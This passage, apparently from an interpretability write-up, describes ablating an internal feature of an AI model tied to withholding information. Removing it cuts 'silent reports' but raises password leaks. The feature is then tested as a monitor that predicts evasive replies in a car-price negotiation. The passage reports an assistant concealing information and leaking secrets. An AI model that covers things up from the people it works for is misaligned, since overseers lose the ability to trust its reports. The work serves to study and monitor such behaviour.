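**Intervention.** If the new label is right, removing the feature's direction should make the assistant more forthcoming in both situations. Removing it lowers the share of silent reports from 50% to 20% and raises the share of attempts in which the assistant gives away the password from 1% to 30%. Removing random directions has almost no effect on either rate, and the assistant completes as many coding tasks as before. A developer who trusted the original label and removed the feature to make the assistant more honest would also have made it leak passwords more often.

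**Prediction of new behaviour.** The developer then writes down a prediction about a setting she has not used, in which the assistant negotiates the sale of a car for an owner who has told it the lowest acceptable price. When a buyer asks for that price, the feature's activity just before the reply should predict whether the assistant will reveal it. She compares the feature with a language model that reads the conversation up to the same point. With false alarms held at 5%, the feature predicts 75% of the evasive replies and the language model predicts 50%. If the language model had done as well as the feature, the feature would have added nothing to the monitor, even if its label was accurate.

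The developer can now use the feature to find replies in which the assistant is probably withholding information. She will also need a record of what each user was entitled to know, so that she can tell whether the assistant was covering something up or keeping a price confidential.
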